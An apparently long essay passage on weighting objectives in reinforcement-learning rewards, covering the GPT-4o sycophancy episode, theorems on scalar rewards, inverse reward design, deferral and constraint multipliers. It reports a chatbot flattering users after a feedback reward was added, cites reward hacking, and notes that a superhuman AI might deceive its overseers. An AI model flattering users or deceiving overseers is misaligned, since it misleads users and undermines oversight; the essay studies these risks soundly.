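OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said its changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been helping to keep sycophancy in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 3 points lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 1 point higher on user feedback. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and feedback a weight of w, flattery changes the total reward by w − 3, so the flattering answer scores higher overall only when w is above 3. A developer who raises w from 1 to 2 sees no harm and may conclude that user feedback is safe to add.

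The update had also looked acceptable before release. According to deeplearning.ai's account of the episode, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem. The testers' instructions covered tone and style but did not explicitly mention sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users liked it in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic, and OpenAI released it. Since people tend to like agreeable answers, these tests probably shared the bias of the new reward signal. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also notes that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. A weight on agreeableness that pleases the average user could still be bad for someone in a crisis.

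I think the change in weights mattered more here than the change in conditions. OpenAI's immediate remedy was to restore an earlier model for the same users with the same kinds of questions, which points to the new reward. But conditions had changed too. In a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, the company said that people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. A degree of agreeableness that is harmless when someone wants help with an email may be dangerous when they want to know whether to stop taking their medication. The two changes overlapped, and OpenAI's account doesn't separate their effects. This would have been a clear case of a hidden weight if OpenAI had left the reward alone and sycophancy had become harmful only because of the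 new use.

The case is therefore good evidence that a system trained with imbalanced reward signals can pass its developer's tests and reach the public, but weaker evidence that a fixed set of weights becomes unsafe when circumstances change.

### What each case tests

The table lists what stayed fixed and what changed in each case. Only the comparison of food and water placements keeps a designer's reward fixed, changes the environment and measures the loss exactly.

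| Case | What was fixed | What changed | How harm was measured | Premise it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (Teoh and colleagues) | The reward used for scoring | The ground, the robot's body and the training weights | Lower score on the fixed reward | None directly; the best weights for learning vary with the environment |
| Food and water placements (Booth and colleagues) | Each expert's reward | The distance between food and water | Fewer fed steps under the best policy | New conditions offer trades that expose a bad rate |
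| Learning settings (Booth and colleagues) | The reward and the task | The discount factor, learning rate or algorithm | Fewer fed steps during training | Designers keep weights because of behaviour in one setup |
| Nine flawed rewards (Pan and colleagues) | The flawed reward | Mainly the agent's capability | Lower true reward | Capable optimisers take the trades a reward favours, in some cases |
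| Island with water (Çağatan and Zhao) | The reward and the task | Model size and amount of training | Low reward, which is also the safety score | Training favours the better-scoring option among those the agent has found |
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | Broadly, the users and their questions | The reward signals and their relative influence | Users' complaints and OpenAI's own review | Acceptable behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good weights |

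## The reply that the weights were wrong, not the single number

In the courier example, raising the weight on broken items from 20 to 30 kept the robot out of the yard, and the reward was a single number both times. A defender of scalar rewards can say that someone chose a bad exchange rate, and that adding up the objectives didn't force them to choose it. Some defenders go further. In their forum post, Vamplew and colleagues recall that after they gave a presentation on multi-objective reinforcement learning in 2015, Richard Sutton said that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

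### One number with a variable exchange rate

A scalar reward doesn't need a constant exchange rate. The designer can let each weight depend on the state s:

r(s) = w₁(s)f₁(s) + w₂(s)f₂(s)

The agent still receives one number per step, but the rate w₂(s)/w₁(s) can vary with the state. At the reservoir, w₂ could be 10 when the fields below the dam are empty and 200 when people are camping there. The two-wheeled robot's reward had this form, because its weight on balance rose as the robot tilted further.

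Correct weights also address the worry that a capable optimiser will sacrifice one objective for another. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* describes a car that saves fuel by not accelerating, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. With a correct weight on fuel, this should almost never happen, because the saving is tiny compared with the harm of a crash. As in the courier example, an agent with the right weights may give up some of one objective for another, but not at the expense of overall utility. So an agent that gives up some safety doesn't necessarily have a faulty reward.

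This holds only for terms that measure outcomes people want. Many driving rewards also include terms for behaviour that usually leads to good outcomes, such as staying near the centre of the lane. Nobody wants fewer lane changes for their own sake, and a penalty on them can discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. If a reward includes only what people want, the right weight for such a term is zero. Knox and colleagues found terms like these in 13 of the 19 papers they surveyed.

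### Which preferences fit into a scalar reward

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a scalar reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out what conditions preferences must meet for this to be true. The preferences are between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries that produce histories with given probabilities. Four of the five conditions come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

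- Completeness: for any two lotteries, people prefer one of them or are indifferent.
- Transitivity: if people like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of some third lottery C doesn't change which of them people prefer.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

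Independence means, for example, that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate. Continuity guarantees an indifference point, such as the odds at which driving and staying parked are equally good under a driving reward.

If preferences meet these four conditions, there is a utility function u over whole histories such that people prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility. These conditions are enough to define a scalar reward, since the reward for each step can be the change it makes to the utility of the history so far. But calculating that reward may require remembering everything that has happened.

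The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, removes the need for memory. Suppose we add the same step t to the beginning of two histories. The condition requires this to multiply the strength of people's preference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on t. Then

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t·h is step t followed by history h. Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward r and a discount γ of this kind exist if and only if preferences meet all five conditions.

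This result helps the defence because the preferences are about histories and don't depend on a particular environment. If a town's preferences meet the five conditions, the matching reward is still correct when the rain gets heavier or the agent moves to another river, as long as the histories record everything the town cares about. However, that reward may be very different from a constant weighting of energy and flood days.

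### What a scalar reward cannot express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider rules that rank policies by their expected returns on several separate rewards. They ask when a scalar reward that depends only on the current state and action can reproduce such a ranking, and conclude that it can do so only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum with constant weights. A scalar reward can also use weights that vary by state, but the ranking then depends on where the gains and losses occur as well as on the totals. The table lists four rules that a scalar reward generally cannot reproduce, along with the special cases in which it can.

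| Rule | How it ranks policies | When a scalar reward can match it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | By the first return, using the next one only to break ties | Every other reward is constant across policies, or ranks them in the same or exactly the opposite order as the first one that matters |
| Constraint | By the second return once the first reaches a limit, and by the first return below the limit | The limit never separates policies, or both rewards rank them identically |
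| Worst objective | By the lowest of the returns | The same return is the lowest, or ties for lowest, under every policy |
| Targets met | By the number of returns that reach their targets | Each target is met by all policies or by none |

These results are about ranking all policies, including bad ones. A scalar reward can always make one chosen policy optimal, provided that the policy doesn't randomise and depends only on the current state. But a designer who already knew the best policy would have little need to train an agent to find it. Skalse and Abate use the stricter test of ranking all policies because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

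Strict priorities violate continuity, since no amount of energy makes up for a slightly higher chance of a flood. For a fixed set of options, this is mostly a problem in principle, because a large enough weight can enforce the priority. If no two policies differ by more than M units of energy, and any two with different numbers of flood days differ by at least δ days, then any weight above M/δ is enough. For the four policies at the reservoir, M is 40 and δ is 1, so a weight of 41 works.

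A weight that enforced a strict priority in training may no longer do so when the environment changes, because larger gains or smaller differences in risk require a larger weight. But it isn't clear that many people want to give strict priority to avoiding every small risk. Almost everything a car does changes its chance of crashing a little, so a car that put avoiding crashes strictly first would probably stay parked. Still, Abouelazm and colleagues recommend rulebooks, which order driving objectives by priority, over weighted sums for handling trade-offs. So at least some designers want priorities of some kind.

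Constraints matter more in practice, since laws and contracts often set limits. Bowling and colleagues note that preferences in constrained problems can violate both independence and continuity. Suppose the reservoir's operators want as much energy as possible while averaging no more than two flood days per season. They prefer the middling lake, with 90 units and one flood day, to the high lake, with 100 units and four. Now suppose they toss a coin each season to choose between one of these lakes and the low lake, which gives 60 units and no floods. With the middling lake, they average 75 units and half a flood day. With the high lake, they average 80 units and two flood days, which is within the limit. They now prefer the option with the high lake, and this reversal violates independence.

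The best mixture within the limit uses the high lake in a third of seasons and the middling lake in the rest, for an average of 93⅓ units. A weight of 3⅓ on flood days makes this mixture optimal. But using the high lake every season then scores just as well, so the reward alone doesn't keep the operators within the limit.

Memory removes some of these limits. Suppose a robot packs two kinds of parts and the value of a crate depends on whichever part it has fewer of. The best part to add next depends on what is already in the crate, so a reward based only on the current action fails. If the state includes both counts, the robot can receive a scalar reward whenever the smaller count rises. Adding memory in this way doesn't work for the flood limit, because that limit applies to an average over many seasons. Vamplew and colleagues explain in their post that an agent that receives one combined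 number can maximise the average utility of its runs, but not the utility of its average results.

Caution about the total return causes a similar problem. Someone cautious may prefer a policy that always returns 5 to one that returns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise, although the second has the higher average. The usual way to represent this preference is to apply a curved utility function to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no reward based only on the current state and action reproduces the curved totals for every history. Such a reward can only rescale the total or add a constant to it. Storing the total so far in the state can solve this, but few standard agents do so, so the limit matters in practice.

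Vamplew and colleagues describe a reward for maximising one objective once another has reached a threshold. Nobody can tell whether the threshold has been met until the run ends, so the agent gets no reward before then and learns slowly. The agent also needs the running total for each objective as part of its state. They ask why an agent that already has this information should not learn from it directly.

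In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones instead of ranking them all. In one example, an agent has the same two actions in each of two states, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. Any scalar reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the unacceptable ones optimal. Two rewards, each with a minimum return, can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones. The first reward adds 1 whenever the agent takes the second action, and the other subtracts 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, never taking that action returns 0 on the first reward, so a minimum of 2 excludes it. Always taking it returns −10 on the other reward, so a minimum of −8 excludes that policy too.

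Miura also gives general conditions for when rewards can separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. We can represent each policy as a point that records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A single scalar reward with a minimum return can separate the two groups if and only if no mixture of acceptable points coincides with a mixture of unacceptable ones. Several such rewards can separate them if and only if no unacceptable point is itself a mixture of acceptable ones, which is easier to satisfy.

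The two-state example matters mainly in principle. It comes from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by David Abel and colleagues, who attribute such failures to not letting the reward depend on the history. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure in this example to a violation of their fifth condition, and cite later work that fixes it by adding information to the state.

The limit most relevant to agents that move between environments concerns what an agent could do, rather than what it does. Skalse and Abate use the example that an agent should always be able to return to its starting point. In any one environment, a scalar reward can express this by penalising every state from which the agent can't get back. But they prove that, except in trivial cases, no single scalar reward expresses such a requirement in every environment. If somebody locks a corridor that was open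 in training, the old penalties may fall on the wrong states, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The five conditions don't cover this case, because they are about preferences over what happens.

Splitting the reward into several channels doesn't solve this by itself, because each channel still scores only states and actions. Scalar rewards also have no obvious replacement. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and found none that was both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques.

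### Whether a harm has a price

If a flood day has a weight of w, any gain of more than w units of energy outweighs it, however large w is. This is a defect of the weighted sum only if there is no fixed amount of energy for which the town would accept a flood day. If the town would accept one in exchange for 500 units, a weight of 500 is correct, and an agent that accepts one for 501 units is doing what the town wants.

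A scalar reward can represent a town that would not accept a guaranteed flood day for any amount of energy but would accept a tiny increase in the chance of one. Suppose the plant can never produce more than 200 units in a season. If a flood day has a weight of 300, no season's energy can make up for a guaranteed flood day, but just over 0.3 units make up for a one-in-a-thousand chance of one. If production has no upper limit, the value of energy has to level off as the total grows, and a reward can do this if the state includes the total so far.

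The town might instead refuse any increase in the chance of a flood, whatever it gained in return. No finite weight enforces such a strict priority in every environment.

People's everyday choices about danger mostly look like the first case. They cross busy roads for small benefits, though hardly any would agree to certain death for money. The value of a statistical life, which prices only small risks, fits this pattern. So a scalar reward can often represent a harm that people call priceless, but not with a constant weight when the possible gains are unlimited.

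Prohibitions are harder to represent. Many people believe that no gain, however large, would justify a company in knowingly killing someone. A designer can set a penalty larger than any gain available in the task, but a new task may offer a gain that exceeds the penalty, as a longer walk did for the robot beside the lift shaft. The designer could instead forbid the action outright, which is a form of constraint.

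An agent with separate returns for energy and floods still needs a rule that determines whether a thousand units of energy are worth a flood day. Under a weighted sum, enough energy can make up for a flood day, just as it can with a scalar reward, while a strict priority on avoiding floods rules this out. Vector rewards allow rules that scalar rewards can't express, but this is an advantage only if people's true utility includes such a rule, so the dispute is mainly about what people value rather than the number of reward channels.

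### Foresight, explanation and choice

Even if a correct reward exists, people may not be able to write it down. A state-dependent weight has a value in every state, including states nobody thought of. In the automated factory, the designer would have to choose the right weight for a parrot on the production line without having imagined that a parrot could get in. Methods that learn the weights still need some information about such cases.

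Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for constructing a reward from preferences that meet their conditions. But the preferences have to come from people, and completeness requires those people to have a view on every pair of lotteries. Being indifferent between two options is different from having no view, and Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that may be impossible to compare. A town that has never faced a month-long flood may have no view on how it compares with other outcomes, but the reward still ranks it against all of them.

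This is probably the best answer to the defence, because it applies even when a correct scalar reward exists. It also applies to a vector reward if someone sets a fixed rule before deployment for combining its parts.

Another objection is that a scalar reward hides which trade-off the agent made. Vamplew and colleagues say that a single-objective system can report only the state it perceived and that its action maximised reward. An agent with separate estimates for each objective could explain that turning left would take a few seconds longer but halve the chance of hitting someone. Engineers can recover part of this explanation by logging how much each term contributed to the reward. But a log doesn't show what the agent expected to happen to each objective, and a reward model that gives only one score has no separate terms to log. Separate estimates would help here, and a team can train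 them alongside a scalar reward.

People who use vector rewards still have to choose weights. In their post, Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that their preferred agents also combine several values into one, but do it inside the agent, after the rewards arrive. Knox and colleagues note that somebody must often choose how to combine the objectives after multi-objective training, and that many of their checks for bad rewards apply to this choice too. The advantage of vector rewards is that people can choose the weights later, when they know more. If fuel prices change, for example, they can adjust the weight on fuel, often without training the agent again. But when the parrot flies into the production line and nobody is available to decide, the vector agent, like the scalar one, has to act on whatever rule it has.

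The sceptical commenter on the forum post asked what separate channels would add and doubted that they could supply all the information about human values that an AI needs. The author who replied gave three reasons for using separate channels: it is hard to specify one reward that covers everything alignment requires, it is hard or impossible for the agent to learn the best trade-off, and the agent can't learn about rewards it doesn't currently receive.

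The first reason is somewhat persuasive because people may find it easier to describe objectives separately, but they still have to say how to combine them. Learning the best trade-off is impossible only for preferences that a scalar can't express, though it may be slow for others. The third reason is an advantage when preferences change, but it doesn't help with an objective that nobody included in the vector.

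Another commenter called *Reward is Enough* reductionist "almost to the point of being a self-parody", arguing that its supporting arguments would work equally well for the hypothesis that physics is enough. The commenter also complained that the paper didn't examine what real reward signals look like inside. This is a fair criticism of using the reward hypothesis as a safety argument, since knowing that some reward represents our goals is little help in finding it. But the commenter wanted to move further away from reward maximisation, so the criticism doesn't particularly favour vector rewards.

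### Which version of the argument survives

When defenders of scalar rewards reply that the weights were wrong, they accept the weakest version of the criticism, that a hidden weight can cause harm.

A correct scalar reward exists for any preferences that meet the five conditions, and a more capable optimiser only satisfies those preferences better, so the strongest claim, that scalar rewards are unsafe as such, is false. Limits on averages and absolute prohibitions are exceptions, and a designer who replaces them with a finite penalty may cause serious harm. But they are reasons to reject a scalar reward only for particular goals, and a vector reward combined by a weighted sum would fail in the same way.

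The reply also doesn't refute the claim that such harm is a common risk of ordinary practice, because that claim is compatible with good weights existing. On this view, designers keep weights after seeing too few of the trade-offs those weights will determine. State-dependent weights give designers more numbers to get right but no more evidence. How common the harm is remains an empirical question, and the most direct measurement so far comes from the grid world with food and water.

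## Treating the weights as evidence of what the designer wanted

A designer may be unable to choose the right weights for conditions nobody has met, but an agent can keep track of which weights the designer might have meant. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward a designer writes for a particular training environment as evidence of the true reward. The courier robot's designer wrote a weight of 20 on broken items, and a robot that took this number literally would use it at every site. If the robot instead treats the weight as evidence, it concludes only that 20 led to the right route at the training site, as 10 or 40 would have.

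The method assumes that a true reward exists and that the designer had trouble writing it down. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls this specification uncertainty. People could specify their preferences given enough time, but with almost no time they can't tell which specification is right. A town that has no view yet on month-long floods has a different problem, because it has no true weights for the method to infer.

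### Inferring the true weights

The method's central assumption is that designers tend to write weights that produce good behaviour in training:

P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here w̃ stands for the written weights, w* for the true weights and M for the training environment. V is the average value, according to w*, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M. Because ∝ means "proportional to", we divide by the total over all the weights the designer could have written to get a probability. β measures how reliable the designer is. If β is 0, the designer picks weights at random, so they carry no information. The designer almost always picks weights that produce the best available behaviour when β is very large.

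Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each set of true weights:

P(w* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M) × P(w*)

where P(w*), the prior, is how probable those weights seemed before the designer wrote anything.

Suppose that the courier always takes the best route for its weight, that the designer could have written any weight from 0 to 100, and that all true weights in that range seemed equally probable beforehand. If the designer writes 20 and β = 1, a true weight of 30 is 98% as probable as a true weight of 20. A true weight of 60 is only 11% as probable, because a company with that rate would have preferred the corridor to the ramp. With β = 0.1, 60 is still 70% as probable as 20. As β grows, the probability spreads evenly over the weights from 6.25 to 50 and approaches zero elsewhere.

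A written weight of 40 would give the same result as 20, since both lead to the ramp. This is a drawback when the designer had a good reason for the number. If the 20 came from a year of repair bills, it may be better evidence than the robot's route, but the method doesn't use it unless somebody builds it into the prior.

### Planning for the worst plausible weight

The agent still has to choose a plan when it has a range of plausible weights. Maximising expected reward would ignore the uncertainty, because the reward is a weighted sum, so averaging it over the plausible weights gives the same result as using the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample plausible weights and choose the plan with the highest worst-case reward across the sample.

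The table applies both rules to the courier's new site, with all weights from 6.25 to 50 equally likely. In the last row, the yard saves 90 minutes instead of 60.

| Route | w = 6.25 | w = 28.1 (average) | w = 50 (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway, saves 8 minutes | 7.4 | 5.2 | **3** |
| Yard, saves 60 minutes | 44.4 | −10.3 | −65 |
| Yard, saves 90 minutes | 74.4 | 19.7 | −35 |

The cautious robot compares −65 for the yard with 3 for the walkway and takes the walkway, although the written weight of 20 favours the yard. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as keeping the variance of the reward low. This also favours the walkway, whose reward varies by about 4 across the range, compared with 109 for the yard.

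When the yard saves 90 minutes, caution makes the company worse off. At the company's rate of 30, the yard is worth 15 minutes and the walkway 5, so a robot that refuses the yard loses 10 minutes on every round. The cautious robot takes the yard only if it saves more than 128 minutes, but the company would want it to do so whenever it saves more than 80. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

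The worst-case rule also depends on what counts as zero. So far, zero has meant saving no time and breaking nothing. If we score each route relative to the yard instead, the yard always gets 0 and the walkway gets −37 in its worst case, at a weight of 6.25, so the robot now crosses the yard under the same rule. The rule therefore needs a sensible reference point. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring everything against the average outcome in training. With the ramp as its reference, the robot takes the walkway again. But the researchers expect the best reference to depend on the situation.

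Some methods apply caution during training instead of planning. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) treats the available reward as a proxy for the true reward and aims to weaken policy updates where the two are likely to differ greatly.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot should reach a target quickly while staying off grass and lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared a robot that followed the written reward literally with robots that inferred the true reward and planned for the worst case, and counted how often each entered lava.

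In two simple conditions, the robots had direct indicators of terrain. In the first, one indicator detected lava, but its weight made no difference in training because there was no lava. In the second, two sensors agreed in training, but on the test maps one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. In both conditions, the cautious robots entered lava less often than the literal one.

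The other two conditions removed the indicators. The robots instead observed 50 numbers for each cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain, and the written reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the team fitted this reward directly to the numbers, the cautious robots again avoided lava. All the robots did much worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava, so it could easily label a lava cell as the target.

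The untested lava weight is more like the weight on animal safety in the parrot example than the courier's weight, which training at least narrows to a range. Lavaland is also a favourable test for cautious robots, because its only unfamiliar terrain is harmful. Counting visits to lava doesn't measure how much a cautious robot would lose by avoiding unfamiliar things that are harmless or valuable.

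The classifier's failure is one example of how the method depends on its features, the measurements that the weights multiply. The method is limited to rewards that its features can express. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain recorded as red, green and blue colour values, where probably no weighted sum of the three would come close to the true reward.

The inference is also hard to compute. For each possible set of true weights, the method sums over every set of weights the designer could have written, and each term requires working out how the agent would behave in training with those written weights. This is easy with three routes but infeasible in most realistic environments. One approximation sums over only a sample of the weights the designer could have written. Another treats the written reward as β demonstrations of the resulting behaviour, so a more reliable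 designer counts as having given more demonstrations.

The model of the designer may be wrong too. It treats mistakes as random, but in Booth and colleagues' study, experts tended to make the same mistake of scoring how good each situation looked. A method that treats a shared misunderstanding as random noise can assign high probability to the wrong weights.

### Asking the designer better questions

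If several weights remain plausible, the agent can ask about them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an assistant that buys flights. Its user, Alice, wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. In training, the assistant first chooses a $6 flight with a stop, so she adds a penalty for stops and it correctly switches to a $7 nonstop flight. She doesn't notice that she has left out a penalty for overnight flights, and the assistant later buys one because it is cheaper.

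With the method, she would have chosen between two rewards that both omit stops, one leading to the $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but her choice shows how she weighs price against flying overnight. Her finished reward could not show this because it revealed only her favourite flight.

A similar question at the courier's training site is whether the company prefers the corridor or the stairs. The corridor is worth 0 and the stairs 15 − w, so a company that prefers the corridor has a rate w above 15. This narrows the range from 6.25–50 to 15–50. But the yard's ratio of 21.7 is still within that range, so even a complete ranking of the three training routes doesn't determine what to do at the new site.

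Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on flight shopping and on navigation in a grid, with simulated designers who answered 20 questions. After as few as five answers, questions that offered a few rewards to choose from led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did. Selecting the most informative questions improved the results further. But the simulated designers made errors at the rate the method assumed, so these tests don't show what happens when β is wrong.

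One of their results shows that an agent can't always rely on its own estimate of uncertainty. When the method wrongly assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum, its estimated uncertainty became fairly low, but it still performed badly in new environments. The courier could fail in the same way if the cost of breakages rises faster than their number. It might settle on one constant weight and therefore not ask about the yard.

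Mindermann and colleagues also note that their method can't learn the weight of a feature absent from the training environment. *Assisted Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) addresses this by proposing new environments during development. Its method searches for the environment that would most reduce uncertainty about the true reward, and the designer then writes a reward that works there. In a simplified driving task where a car must merge into the leftmost lane, the method improved behaviour in unseen environments more quickly.

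For the courier, the method might propose a site with a yard before the company moves the robot to one. This helps with the shift that Abdel Sadek and colleagues define for goals, in which situations that distinguish the true goal from a proxy are rare in training but common in deployment. But the method can propose only what its simulator can produce, so it won't propose a factory with a parrot if nobody has modelled one. He and Dragan warn that a robot may still fail unexpectedly if deployment is drastically different from the environments available in development.

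*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) avoids the need for a real environment by asking about invented outcomes. The courier's designer could ask the company whether it would break one item to save 28 minutes. If the company's rate is 30, it would refuse, and the designer would learn that the rate is above 28. This answer alone rules out the yard that saves 60 minutes. Four more questions, each halving the remaining range, would narrow it to a width of about 1.4. With more reward terms, each answer eliminates part of a region of possible weights, and the number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms.

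Every new question divides the region that remains, so either answer is consistent with all the earlier ones. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage because the method never has to resolve conflicts. However, a mistaken answer can exclude the true weights, and no later contradiction will reveal the mistake. Their paper focuses on the process and its theory, so it is still unclear how reliably people answer such questions. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum.

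### One reward for each environment

Designers often find that a change to the weights fixes one environment and breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let them write a separate reward for each environment, then combine the results:

P(w* | all written weights) ∝ P(w*) × P(w̃₁ | w*, M₁) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w*, Mₙ)

Each factor is the model from inverse reward design, applied to one environment. Suppose the courier's designer writes a weight of 10 for the training site, which leads to the ramp, and 100 for the new site, which leads to the walkway. The two weights are compatible, although they differ, because any weight between 21.7 and 50 leads to the ramp at the training site and the walkway at the new one. The method therefore concentrates probability on that range.

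Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people who set weights for a grid navigation task and 60 who set them for a simulated robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Each participant wrote a separate reward for each environment and also tried the usual method of finding one reward for all of them. On average, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. The combined reward's regret, or shortfall from the best possible return, was also 69.8% lower in new environments.

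In further studies on the grid task, this advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. With two kinds, or with all five, the two methods performed about the same. The saving in time was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

One of these studies, by Ratner and colleagues, bears directly on the claim that many weights can pass the same test. They measured how many rewards produced the desired path in each environment, and how many did so in all of them. Regret in new environments was highest when both numbers were large and lowest when both were small. So the sets of environments where the most rewards worked tended to give the least reliable rewards. But the study used only one set of environments for each combination of large and small numbers, so other differences between the sets may explain part of the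 result.

Participants could see the path they had to reproduce, whereas a real designer has to decide which path is right. That designer might make the same wrong trade-off in every environment, and combining the rewards wouldn't correct it. Ratner and colleagues also planned with the average of the plausible rewards, so their results don't show whether planning for the worst case would have helped.

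### Carrying old weights over to new objects

More recent methods use language models to work out what a reward should mean in an unfamiliar setting. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) starts with demonstrations of a task, such as putting a paintbrush in a backpack. GPT-4o compares these with movements the person did not prefer and infers an intent, such as packing art supplies, without the person having to state it. When the robot later meets modelling clay, the language model matches the clay to the paintbrush, and the robot applies the reward it has already learned. The language model labels irrelevant objects as distractors.

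Tests of GIFT covered four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects and measured how often it could tell which of two movements a person would prefer. It beat the next best method by 20% on the two harder tasks and 7% on the two easier ones. Some of the other methods matched objects by appearance or by similar descriptions, which could confuse a paintbrush with a toothbrush. GIFT also identified the relevant objects in tests with a physical robot arm.

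This helps decide which objects a reward applies to, but it doesn't check the trade-off weights. In the tests, each object either matched a training object or counted as a distractor. If a robot learned to store a diamond ring and later matches a laptop to it, the laptop gets the ring's weight, even if their owner values them differently. Any mistake in the original weight also carries over. Amin and colleagues note that GIFT doesn't yet abstain when it is uncertain about the intent, so it can't by itself prompt a robot to ask for help.

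People can also state their preferences directly. *Masked IRL* (2025) learns from both demonstrations and language commands, because language alone is too ambiguous to convey exactly what somebody wants. For example, a courier who is asked to be careful with the parcels can infer that breakages matter, but not whether they should have a weight of 20 or 30 in the reward.

### Deferring to people and reviewing decisions

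When an agent is too uncertain about a trade-off, Vamplew and colleagues want it to defer to a responsible person or, if it can't, to try to shut down safely.

To decide whether to ask, the courier could check whether the same route is best under all the plausible weights. At the new site it isn't, so the courier would ask. If the yard saved only 20 minutes, the walkway would be best under all of them and the courier could carry on. Asking can also reduce the time lost to caution. If the yard saves 90 minutes, one answer from the company would save 10 minutes on every later round.

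Vamplew and colleagues present this ability as an advantage of keeping objectives separate. The agent does need separate measurements to work out how different weights would change its choice. But it could still receive a single number as its reward, as the robots in Lavaland did, if it also kept track of other plausible weights. I think deferral is therefore a stronger argument against treating one set of weights as certain than against scalar rewards.

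The proposal also includes a cycle of review and adjustment. The agent first learns a set of policies that covers the possible preferences between its objectives, then selects and carries out the one that best fits current preferences. An overseer, which may be a person, the agent itself or another AI system, reviews the outcome after an incident or as part of a regular inspection.

The right correction depends on what went wrong. If the agent predicted the outcomes correctly but made an unwanted trade-off, the overseer can select another policy without retraining. If its predictions were wrong or very uncertain, it needs more training. If the review reveals an objective the designers left out, they have to change the system itself. Vamplew and colleagues don't regard this process as a guarantee, because a superhumanly intelligent AI might deceive its overseers or act in ways too complex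 for them to understand.

Deferral works best when waiting does little harm and the agent can stop safely. The courier can wait in the corridor while somebody answers its question, but a car that is uncertain at high speed may not have a safe way to stop. Asking about every small uncertainty would also give up much of the benefit of automation, so someone has to weigh safety against output when deciding how much uncertainty justifies an interruption.

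When an agent has no time to ask, as with the parrot on the production line, it has to act on its current estimate of what people want. For rules that a designer isn't sure about, *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) recommends learning from feedback, starting from a prior as strong as the designer's confidence. But it concludes that no design is certain to survive if a single violation would end the deployment.

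## Letting the weights change: constraints, selectable weights and learned weights

The courier's owners could set a limit, such as an average of half a broken item per round, and let an algorithm find a weight that keeps the robot within it. They would then not have to guess how many saved minutes a broken item is worth. They could also train the robot under many weights and choose one later, or use an algorithm that revises the weights during training. Whether any of these methods prevents harm in new conditions depends on what makes the weights change and whether they keep changing after training.

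### How a multiplier enforces a limit

A constraint is a requirement with a stated limit. A common training method gives each constraint a multiplier λ, a weight that the algorithm keeps adjusting:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(violation − limit))

Here "violation" means the measured amount of whatever the constraint limits, such as broken items, and η sets the size of each adjustment. The multiplier λ rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while the agent is under it, but never below zero. The agent learns from its ordinary reward minus λ times the violation. If η is zero, λ never changes, and Ramirez and colleagues point out that this is just a fixed penalty.

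Suppose the courier's limit is 0.5 broken items per round, η is 2 and λ starts at 0. For simplicity, assume the robot always takes the best route for the current λ and breaks exactly the average number of items on that route. At the training site it starts on the stairs, where it breaks one item per round, so λ rises by 1 each round. Once λ passes 6.25, the ramp is better, and λ falls by 0.6 each time the robot uses it. After that, λ stays near 6.25 and the robot switches between the two routes, averaging 0.5 broken items per round.

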